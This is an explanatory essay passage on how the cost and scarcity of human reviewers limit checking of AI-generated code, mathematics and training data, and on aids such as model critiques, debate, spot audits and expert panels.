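Running a cheap automatic check before human review can lower the price per kept example. Suppose the check costs one cent per candidate and removes 30 of every 100, all of which people would have rejected. People then judge only the other 70, and the price per kept example falls to $2.63. But if the check also removes good candidates of a rare type, the human judges never see them.

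A project can run out of time for human judging before it runs out of money. At the same acceptance rate, keeping a million examples requires about 1.85 million judgements. At three minutes each, that is more than 92,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

### More output than people can review

In June 2025, the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes merged per engineer. Ten months later, it had nearly reached it. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, automated reviews covered more changes than human reviews did, and more of the human reviews were approvals without a comment.

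The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes. The lighter review may therefore have done little harm, perhaps because the automated reviewers caught errors or the code was good enough. But some defects may take longer to appear. The evidence comes from one company that was unusually keen on AI and was producing software rather than training data, but anyone who wants people to judge synthetic code would face the same shortage of reviewers.

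The shortage is worse in research mathematics, because few people can judge each result. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. An expert who needed one 40-hour week per manuscript would take about 16 years of full-time work to check them all.

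OpenAI also translated many of the proofs into Lean so that a computer could check them. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the translations covered about 42% of the main results. Such checks can be quick. According to OpenAI figures reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, took 88 hours to find and 17 to formalise and verify.

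On the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody could have read all the manuscripts in a day.

Experts still have to decide whether a formal statement matches the original problem and whether the result is new. Even people close to the work can get this wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems. As The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found the solutions in existing papers. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the owner didn't know of a solution.

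### Ways to help human judges

Model-written critiques can point a reviewer to a suspected error, as they did in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues. McAleese and colleagues found in 2024 that people preferred a model's critiques of faulty code to human ones in 63% of cases where the errors had occurred naturally. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with it did so less often than the model alone. Critiques may not save much time overall. In the *Level Up!* survey, developers who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up, although teams with too much to review may be more likely to adopt it.

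Splitting a judgement into parts lets a reviewer check one claim at a time, but small errors add up. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims, an answer with ten sound claims has a 40% chance of having at least one rejected. Splitting also doesn't make every part easy to judge. In the last round of *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, the author agreed with one model judge on only 20 of 30 parts and with the other on only 22.

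In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and each can strengthen its case by exposing the other's mistakes. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the human judges had not read. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. They had no time limit, and one of the two answers was always right, whereas training data often lack a correct alternative for the second model to defend. Wen and colleagues write that most research on such aids, with the exception of the study by Saunders and colleagues, had not tested them on errors that mislead people.

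Spot audits cost much less than judging every example. If a careful expert checks 300 randomly chosen examples and finds no errors, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the examples are wrong. At $20 per check, this costs $6,000 however large the set is. The audit measures the error rate but doesn't find the remaining errors. It also works only if the expert can recognise the mistakes that the first judges missed.

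Panels can provide that better judgement when their members have enough time and work independently. The answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading task came from three to five people with no time limit. Five people spending 15 minutes each on a question use 25 times as much labour as one person giving a three-minute verdict. That is too expensive for every example, but a developer could use a panel to audit a sample and to settle cases where cheaper judges disagree.
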